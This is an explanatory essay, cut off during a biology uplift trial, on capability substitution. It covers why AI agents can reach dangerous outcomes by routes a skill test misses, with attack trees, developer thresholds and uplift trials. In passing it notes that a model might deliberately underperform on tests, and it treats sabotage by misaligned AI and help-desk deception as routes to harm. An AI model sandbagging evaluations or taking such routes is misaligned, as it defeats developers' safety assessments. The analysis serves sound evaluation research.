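# Capability substitution: how AI agents can reach a dangerous outcome without the skill a test measures

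## What dangerous capability tests measure and what is concluded from them

Before developers release an AI model, they want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. They cannot let the harm happen to find out, so they test skills that it seems to require and draw conclusions from the scores. But a low score may be weak evidence of safety, because the model may be able to cause the harm without the tested skill. Similarly, a robot that cannot pick a lock may still get into a locked building by asking the caretaker for the key.

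Capability substitution is a weak point in that reasoning. The term means reaching an outcome by another route when the skill normally used for it is weak or missing, where a route is one sequence of steps that ends in the harmful outcome. It has four main forms:

- Tools: a model that cannot write an attack program runs one that somebody else published.
- Delegation: a model that reads laboratory images badly passes them to a second model that reads them well.
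- Persistence: a model that succeeds at some step once in a hundred attempts makes three hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent and failure costs nothing, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.
- Social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access or information: a model that cannot break into an account talks a help desk into resetting the password.

In each of these cases, the model gets no better at the skill it was bad at, so a test of that skill would give the same low score before and after.

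### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

An AI agent has all of these options, whereas a model that only answers questions has few of them unless a person acts for it. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without someone approving each step. Delegation is ordinary behaviour for such a system. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, gives a similar definition of an agent, and its examples of what agents do include taking actions on the web and "delegating tasks to other agents".

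Most of what makes a model an agent is the scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do very different things in a chat window and in a good scaffold. Because a score therefore reflects the whole system, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the system's tools, settings and computing budget in what a tester has to specify.

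Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what the same system achieves with better prompting, tools or training, or a larger computing budget. The gap can arise simply because testers overlook a technique. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in its safety policy's change log that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before answering, or letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought a large shortfall in measured performance was unlikely.

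A model may also score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities because it has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and declines to take part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document in which the developer reports its tests of the new model, describes running several biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without this training. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed.

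### The main kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is a set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, far above the human expert average of 0.221. This shows that the model answered these questions better than experts did, but not whether it could guide a beginner through a failed experiment.

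Single-skill tasks require the model to do a piece of work. The classic format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag task, in which the player retrieves a hidden piece of data from a vulnerable system. Other cyber tests require writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to gain unauthorised access. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of this sort. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a biological example in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have read them beforehand.

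Both formats are skill-specific evaluations, which score one ability in isolation. Agent tasks require a system to combine abilities. It has to plan, use tools and correct its own work until it has a finished product, and it may choose the intermediate steps itself. Turner describes an agent task that Sequitur Research ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to see how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The model worked on three harmless stand-in organisms and then had to design a check of its first findings.

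Trials with human participants instead measure uplift, which is the change in what a person or group can achieve with an AI system compared with what they can achieve without it. Carro and colleagues exclude these trials from their account of capability evaluation because in them the AI's help is an intervention, like a drug in a clinical trial, and the researcher has to measure its effect on people. A model's own score is a poor guide to uplift if users can't follow the model's advice or could have found it in a library.

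Expert red teaming resembles an uplift trial but is less controlled. Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they get, often without a comparison group that works without the model.

The last type of test is the simulated attack. In cybersecurity, these tests run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a multi-step attack can run from start to finish. Anthropic has a similar test for propaganda, in which a model plans and runs a covert influence campaign in simulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (strong models score so near the top that it no longer separates them) and the campaign's targets were also simulated. Simulated attacks come closest to outcome-based measurement, which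 measures whether, how often and at what cost a system reaches the harmful end state by any available route, but they still depend on how well the simulation resembles the real world.

### The rule-out argument

However a developer tests, a low score is reassuring only with some further reasoning. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The harm requires skill S.
2. Test T measures skill S.
3. The system fails test T.
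4. Therefore the system cannot cause the harm.

This is the rule-out argument. Capability substitution is an objection to premise 1. If a system can cause the harm without S, the conclusion does not follow, even when T is a perfect test and the system lacks S.

Premises 2 and 3 can also be wrong. A test may be a poor measure of the skill. For example, Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests, on the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that the scores are meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work biologically. A system may also fail a test that it would have passed with better elicitation. Testers can fix these problems by writing harder questions, building a stronger scaffold, or spending more on computing. But improving T does not make premise 1 any more likely to be true, because premise 1 is a claim about all the ways of doing harm in the world. It holds only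 if S is a bottleneck, a step that every feasible route must pass through.

Developers seldom state the argument in full, but their announcements often use its terms, usually to say that they cannot rule a capability out. In 2025 Anthropic ran many biology tests on Claude Opus 4, including trials of weapons-acquisition uplift, expert red teaming, virology tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model concluded that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that requires its third tier of safeguards, so it applied them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an upcoming model, Astra.

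Saying that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is a weaker claim than saying that the model has it. It means that the reassuring argument no longer holds, usually because the model has begun to pass the tests, and that the developer will act as though the danger were real. This is a sensible way to use the argument, since a mistake leads to some unnecessary safeguards. The argument is riskier when a developer does rule out a capability and relaxes its precautions accordingly. By February 2026, Anthropic had written of its threshold for AI that automates AI research that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

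### What the thresholds refer to

In a developer's safety framework, a threshold is a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Song and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all committed to making deployment decisions depend on risk assessments of this kind. If a company defines a threshold by a skill, its policy assumes premise 1, but a threshold defined by an outcome, or by what a certain kind of user could achieve, covers any route to that result, at least as written.

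The table sorts seven thresholds this way. Four come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, 2026. The other three are the "High" thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

| Threshold | Skill | User or team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical or biological weapons | None | People with a basic technical background | Obtaining and deploying a weapon with catastrophic potential |
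| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Scarce human expertise | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new agent from end to end |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Autonomous operation and subterfuge | None; the AI itself acts | Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Anthropic: automated research | None | None | Replacing all its research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
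| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | None | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI: self-improvement | That of a mid-career research engineer | Every OpenAI researcher | An effect equal to giving each one such an assistant |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity | None | None | Removal of existing bottlenecks |

Most of these definitions leave the route to the outcome fairly open. The two biology thresholds for low-skilled users are similar, and neither requires the model to be good at virology or any other particular skill. Both would cover a novice who succeeded with mediocre advice, a lot of patience and a helpful supplier.

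To define how much a model helps, OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would look harmless compared with the one before it, even if the total increase in help over several models was large.

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold differs from the others in that it applies to AI systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons of this kind. Here a model substitutes for a person. Capability substitution as defined above is broader, and includes ways around whatever the model itself lacks. The policy also frames the test as whether a well-resourced group, using the model, could do the whole job from design to deployment when it would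 otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes add that the group would have millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from leading programmes, that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists in the world, and that the consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

This wording dates from May 2026. Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", but the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, saw it as a weakening of the policy. The older wording covered models that could significantly help threat actors in general, while the new wording covers only one kind of help. Mowshowitz objected that this assumes a shortage of top experts is the only bottleneck that matters and that creating a novel pathogen really does require such an expert. His objection to the policy is also an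 objection to premise 1.

Soon after the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, as Mowshowitz describes it, that statement would have been very hard to reconcile with the judgement. The new definition can also be read more generously, because its restatement about a team describes an outcome, and which reading applies in practice depends on the tests.

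### The biology judgements of 2026

Anthropic calls the capability for non-novel weapons CB-1 and the capability for novel ones CB-2. In the autumn of 2026, it released three strong models in ten weeks and judged all three to be on the same side of each threshold. The most complete evidence is for the first model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and the judgement on the second model relies heavily on that evidence.

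Anthropic no longer tries to rule out CB-1 capabilities. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long agent tasks in virology, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On the DNA-screening test, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 targets. Anthropic rightly treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities despite this one low score and applied the matching safeguards, which include automatic filters on conversations and controls on who may bypass them.

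The CB-2 judgement does rule out the capability, and it rested largely on human judgement. Specialists in biological and chemical defence rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which suggests that the scores depend on the rater as well as the model. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

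Anthropic also ran an exercise with Frontier Design Group in which five PhD-level biologists, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists, and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team without one beat one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The portfolio also included automated tests, among them a modelling task on RNA sequences with results from 57 human participants for comparison.

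Anthropic concluded from this evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for scarce talent, because its novel ideas were weak, its strategic judgement and technical calibration were poor, and it made mistakes that take real expertise to catch. That conclusion holds only if a capable team could not fill these gaps from elsewhere, and the evidence on that is mixed. The crop exercise suggests that generalists with the model can make up for most of a missing specialism, although it had only five teams and the task was defensive. Anthropic's science fellows, who attempted the harmful version of such a task, produced plans that graders rated only marginally feasible. But users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, so users can supply some of the missing judgement, and the team in Anthropic's definition would include recent PhDs.

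Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic argued mainly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. It said that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. Arguing from one model to the next saves work, but any mistake in the first judgement carries over to the second. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design among the outside testers.

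Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a larger 16-hour exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, of whom 13 and 14 respectively said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But an expert team wrote the best report, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. As with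 earlier models, Anthropic's main criticism was that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but was unhappy with how Anthropic reached it, because the numbers had gone up again and nobody had stated what number would have crossed the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around these models' failures, and doubts that tests of this kind will give warning beforehand.

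## Why failing one skill test does not rule out harm

Better testing cannot fix the first premise of the rule-out argument, that the harm requires the tested skill. Engineers who study accidents and break-ins have long used diagrams to let others check claims like this. Each diagram shows the harm at the top and, below it, the combinations of events that could cause it.

### Attack trees and fault trees

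In computer security, the diagram is called an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, is at the top. Under it are four ways to get there: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Some of these branch again. For example, the attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which works only if the owner says the combination aloud while the attacker is listening.

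Any one branch is enough at an OR junction in the tree, as with the four ways to open the safe, while an AND junction requires every branch to succeed, as with the two halves of eavesdropping. An analyst marks each step at the bottom as possible or impossible, then works upwards. In Schneier's example, the attacker cannot pick the lock but can still cut the safe open or bribe the owner.

Costs follow a similar rule. The analyst adds up the costs of all the branches at an AND, where the attacker needs every one, and takes the cheapest branch at an OR, where any one is enough. In the safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Schneier then supposes that better pay makes the person who knows the combination harder to bribe, raising the price to $80,000. The cheapest such attack now costs $60,000, because another route (presumably hired thugs) is cheaper than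 the bribe, so adding $60,000 to the price of the bribe adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

Attack trees took their structure from fault trees, which describe accidents. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey *Fault Tree Analysis*. The nuclear industry took up quantitative risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation put the chance of mission success so low that the agency avoided such estimates until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

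*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) explains that a fault tree has component failures at the bottom and an attack tree has an attacker's actions, but the junctions work alike. The big difference in practice is that an attacker who finds one branch closed can try another, which a broken pump cannot do.

### When a failed test is enough

A cut set is a set of bottom-level events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two processors and a single data bus. While the computer is in use, it goes down if the bus fails or if both processors fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, use the term "minimal attack" for a minimal cut set in an attack tree.

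Failing a test of skill S rules out harm only if S is a bottleneck, meaning that every minimal cut set includes a step that requires S. Suppose an agent has no skill S at all, so that every step requiring S fails. Any successful attack contains at least one minimal cut set, so if all of them require S, the agent cannot cause the harm. If even one does not require S, the agent may still be able to take that route.

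This is easy to check on a finished tree. The analyst marks the steps that need S as impossible and all other steps as possible, then checks whether the goal is still reachable. It is much harder to know that the tree is finished. Schneier recommends passing a draft to other people, perhaps over several months, and still admits that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". A missing route can make an ordinary step look like a bottleneck, but it cannot hide a real one. Analysts can hide a real bottleneck by including routes that nobody could carry out.

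A developer without a bottleneck to test can test a path set instead, which is fault tree engineers' term for a group of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. A bottleneck is a path set with one member. If a harm has three alternative first steps, a system that truly cannot do any of them cannot cause the harm, but failing at one or two would prove little.

Whether lacking a skill prevents harm also depends on the attacker. Schneier observes that bored graduate students may probe a system but are unlikely to resort to bribery, so a defender worried only about students can ignore attacks that rely on it. Likewise, a skill can be a bottleneck for an AI model in a chat window but not for the same model in a scaffold with a web browser and an email account.

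### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent must get into a company's network and then move through it to reach some data. It can get in by using a new exploit (chance 0.02), entering a reused password (0.10) or deceiving an employee (0.04). Once inside, it has a 0.5 chance of reaching the data. For now, we assume that these chances are independent and that the agent can try all three ways in.

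Each of the three minimal cut sets pairs one way in with the move through the network. The agent stays outside only if all three ways in fail, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.96, or about 0.847. It therefore gets in about 15.3% of the time. The move through the network then succeeds half the time, so the agent's chance of reaching the data is about 7.7%.

If an accurate test finds that the agent has no exploit skill, its chance of success becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.96), which is still 6.8%. If the agent instead could not move through the network, its chance would be zero, however good it was at getting in.

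An exploit test would mislead a developer here who assumed exploits were the only way in, even though it measured the skill correctly. That developer would put the risk at 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, which is less than a seventh of the true figure. The test would still be worth running. With perfect exploit skill the agent would succeed half the time, so a high score would be a serious warning, but a low score would be much less informative.

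The three routes in are probably not independent, since a company that is careless about passwords may be careless about other things too. This matters little here, because the exploit route adds at most 2 percentage points to the chance of getting in. Removing it therefore lowers the overall chance by at most 1 point, as long as the probability of the second step stays at 0.5. The overall chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the three routes always worked at the same companies, to 8%, if they never did.

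Treating routes that share a step as entirely separate gives the wrong probability. For the three routes here, it would combine chances of 1%, 5% and 2% into 7.8%, because it counts the move through the network separately for each route. The error is small in this example but can be large in others. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe an AND whose two branches are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The correct result is 0.1, but multiplying the branches gives 0.01. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that calculations on trees with shared steps are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every large tree.

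### Repeated attempts and common causes

An agent with a 6.8% chance of success at one company can raise its overall chance by trying many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 6.8% per company, the chance of at least one success is about 51% with ten companies and 97% with 50.

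| The agent's abilities | One company | At least one of 50 companies |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | 7.7% | 98% |
| No exploit skill | 6.8% | 97% |
| No use of reused passwords | 3.0% | 78% |
| No deception of employees | 5.9% | 95% |
| Perfect exploit skill | 50% | Almost 100% |
| No ability to move through networks | 0% | 0% |

Across 50 companies, the agent's modest exploit skill adds about one percentage point to its chance of success. The 97% is the chance of breaching at least one company, not a particular one. That may be enough for a criminal who wants money from anybody, but not for a spy who wants one ministry's files.

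A bottleneck is also less reassuring when the agent can make many attempts, unless its success rate at that skill is zero. If its chance of moving through a network were 0.01 instead of 0.5, it would succeed against about 0.15% of companies. If it attacked a thousand companies, it would have a 78% chance of succeeding against at least one. No finite number of trials can show that a success rate is exactly zero. An agent that fails all of 100 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

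The formula doesn't hold when attempts fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common cause failure. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example, a spare part comes from the same manufacturer as the original, so one manufacturing defect can disable both. Multiplying the two failure rates would make the system look much safer than it is.

In the network example, the error can also make the agent look more dangerous than it is. So far, the 0.5 has represented luck that varies from company to company. Suppose instead that the agent is equally likely to be able to move through all networks of this kind or none of them. Its chance against one company is still 6.8%, but its chance against 50 is now only about 50%, because half the time it gets stuck in every company it enters. Adding more targets hardly raises that chance. Testers cannot distinguish these cases from an average success rate, so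 they need to know whether the agent succeeds occasionally on every task or reliably on some of them.

A common cause can also make a successful attack far worse. If all 50 companies relied on one vulnerable supplier, an attacker might break into all of them at once. In the extreme case, where one random draw decides the outcome for all 50, the chance of any break-in is 6.8%, but a success means 50 break-ins. The average number of break-ins is 3.4 in all of these versions. Ruijters and Stoelinga recommend adding a common cause to the tree as a separate event when it is likely enough to matter. An expert has to notice it first, because it depends on facts the tree leaves out.

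A failed attempt may also lead somebody to shut the operation down. If each failure carried a 10% risk of this, the agent's chance of ever succeeding would level off at about 42%, no matter how many companies were left to try.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as with tea and coffee. They call them complements if more of one is of little use without the other, as with left and right shoes. Branches under an OR are substitutes, and branches under an AND are complements.

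The agent without exploit skill gets back to its original 7.7% overall chance of success if its chance of getting in with reused passwords rises from 10% to 11.8%. No improvement with passwords makes up for being unable to move through the network. If the agent managed that step one time in twenty, even guaranteed entry would give it only a 5% chance overall. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one when it opens a route that avoids the weak one, but the steps that the routes share limit how much it can help.

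Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list a measure called "min skill" that applies the same distinction to difficulty. A route is as hard as its hardest step, and a goal is as hard as its easiest route. Suppose writing an exploit has a difficulty of 9, deceiving an employee 7, moving through the network 6 and using a reused password 3. The easiest route combines the reused password with moving through the network, so the goal has a difficulty of 6. Making exploits harder to write would not change that.

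A risk model that multiplies capability by autonomy by access treats the three factors as complements, meaning that harm requires all of them. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. It is easy to build in this assumption without noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this assumption needs to be justified for the particular route to harm. For example, a model without direct access to tools can still cause harm through a person who acts on its output.

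The same ability can also be replaceable at one step and necessary at another. An agent might have several ways into a network besides programming, but need to program once inside. A test of general programming would then measure a bottleneck, even though a test of exploit writing would not.

### What evaluations can and cannot establish

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) applied the bottleneck condition to AI evaluations. Evaluators give a model "proxy tasks" that stand in for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing a proxy task supports a claim of safety only if the model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. An alternative path that nobody anticipated would undermine the claim. They add that tests of existing models also assume that evaluators have considered every relevant threat and elicited everything the model can do.

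In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because a model that fails a task may only need better elicitation. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws in a certain class. With a different scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

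In-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its context without further training, makes it even harder to set an upper bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task could acquire what it lacks this way. So even a correctly identified bottleneck may not hold for long if the model can learn the missing skill while doing the task.

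Developers also test for "precursor" capabilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, to get early warning. If the dangerous capability does not depend on the precursor, or the two arrive together, the developer gets no warning.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about misuse by people, because evaluators need to find only the routes that attackers could find. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training it further on the dangerous task. This advantage disappears if attackers obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It may be enough against amateurs but too small against a state. Barnett and Thiergart thought that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard, though it could be met. They see no comparable standard that evaluators could meet for a model acting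 on its own, which might deliberately do badly in tests or notice routes that people overlook.

Barnett and Thiergart's claim about upper bounds is right about tests by themselves, but it would be too strong for safety arguments in general, because knowledge from outside the test can supply the missing premise. If every route to some harm requires a physical material that a few suppliers control, then good evidence that the agent cannot obtain the material is good evidence against the harm, whatever else the agent can do. They say only that a failed evaluation is not strong evidence on its own, which is consistent with this example.

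*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and have outside experts review them. It also proposes that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still ask for the list of assumptions, which would at least show outsiders which step the developer believes is a bottleneck.

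### Low scores and general weakness

A model's abilities tend to be correlated, although this section has so far treated them as independent. A model that cannot write an exploit may also be bad at most other things an attack requires, in which case its low score is a symptom of general weakness. This correlation gives the argument that failing one test rules out harm a better defence than logic alone.

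The evidence for such a link is strong. Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Statistical methods that look for a few hidden quantities behind many scores also support the link. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the share was 79% for 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks.

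In the network example, a tester might respond to the failed exploit test by halving all the other chances too. The agent's chance of succeeding against one company would drop from 6.8% to 1.7%, but its chance of succeeding against at least one of 50 independent companies would still be about 58%.

Some of the correlation also comes from models improving over time. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 on almost any test, which makes all tests appear to agree. Epoch AI warns about this effect, and Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. A developer, however, wants to compare a new model with its contemporaries. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that on four benchmarks, the share explained by one factor fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived later in 2024. This decline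 may not be real, because the last group contained only four models and Zhu's larger and newer data still show one dominant factor.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number for each model predicts its scores well, but acknowledges that one model can lead in coding while another leads at handling images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller pattern besides general capability, in which models are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and apparently also at mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to the Claude models, which often show this pattern. Such a model could fail a test based on laboratory images and still be a very capable agent.

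These correlations also come from tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar work. They do not show whether a model that writes poor exploits is also poor at deceiving a help desk. Logging in with a reused password takes little skill anyway. The correlations also do not cover borrowed abilities. A model that runs a published attack tool relies on the skill of the tool's author, which is unrelated to the model's own.

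A low score on one skill test is decent evidence of safety for a small or old model that does badly at everything, but poor evidence for a leading model with one weak spot. A tester who has the model's other scores should look at them instead of guessing them from one.

### Imagined routes and unfalsifiable claims

An opposite worry is that the case against the rule-out argument would defeat every safety claim. Someone can always imagine another route to harm. If that were enough to reject a safety claim, nobody could defend one, even for a pocket calculator.

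Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, analysed this problem for computer security. People can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but they can never observe that it is secure, because it may still fail later. No evidence can therefore refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, since that would require identifying a system that is secure without it. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that does not refute the advice to use a longer one.

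As a result, new information can add a precaution to the list but never remove one, so precautions pile up and nobody can say which matter most. Herley notes that using a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. An AI developer who added a safeguard for every imagined route to harm would have the same problem.

Despite this asymmetry, the safety claim that a harm requires skill S is falsifiable, because a single case of the harm without S would refute it. Evidence can confirm but never refute the claim that some route without S exists, so critics who rely on that claim to reject a rule-out also need to give evidence for it.

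Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a claim should hold. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because anyone can reply to a failed attack that the attacker was not motivated enough. "Given a good enough scaffold" is vague in the same way. A useful objection would specify the agent, its tools, its budget and the target. For example, a critic could predict that a certain agent with a web browser and $100 will get into at least one of 50 test networks without writing an exploit. A tester can run that experiment and find out whether the prediction is wrong.

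*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do and Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. A developer would publish its tree and name the bottleneck, other people would look for a way around it, and the developer would revise the claim if they found one. A claim that has survived a long search by capable people deserves more trust than one that nobody has tried to break, though the search never proves it. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart's comparison with attackers gives some idea of how long the search must last. It can begin with existing routes, such as published attack tools, second models and help desks that reset passwords.

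## Randomised trials of people working with AI

A model can also reach an outcome through a person who follows its advice. The person adds physical work, patience and common sense to the model's knowledge. To measure what they can do together, researchers give an AI model to some volunteers and not to others, set everyone the same harmless task, and compare the results.

### How an uplift trial works

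In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to the AI at random. If volunteers chose for themselves, the most motivated or able might choose the AI more often, and researchers could mistake their motivation or skill for the model's help. The control group works without AI but can usually search the internet, since a would-be attacker could do that anyway.

Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, so a trial can find none because nobody in either group succeeds or because nearly everybody does. The second case offers little reassurance, since it means people can reach the outcome without AI. The difference can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that trials do not always find.

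Before the trial starts, researchers name a primary endpoint, the outcome they will use to answer their main question. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that looked best by chance. They also calculate statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. A trial with 90% power misses such an effect one time in ten. Power depends on the number of participants and how often they succeed, so a trial in which almost everyone fails has little power.

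Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of this kind. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants. AI is harder to test than a drug. Participants know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect how they perform. The developer may change the model partway through a trial. Members of the control group can also easily get access to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they may use commercial AI tools after hours and that search engines now have AI built in. Any such use makes the groups more alike, so the trial underestimates the uplift.

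One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that researchers have to restrict participants to a few pathways to make a study feasible, and that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others. The first premise of the rule-out argument has the same problem, except that here a person is working with the model.

### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind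 and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and graders did not know who had used AI. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

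Only nine people managed it, four with AI and five without. The table combines that result with the rates for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
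| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the other group, which is a significant difference. That comparison is weaker because people were randomly assigned before the sessions began, and AI may have influenced who kept coming. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed each step, except for the last one in cloning.

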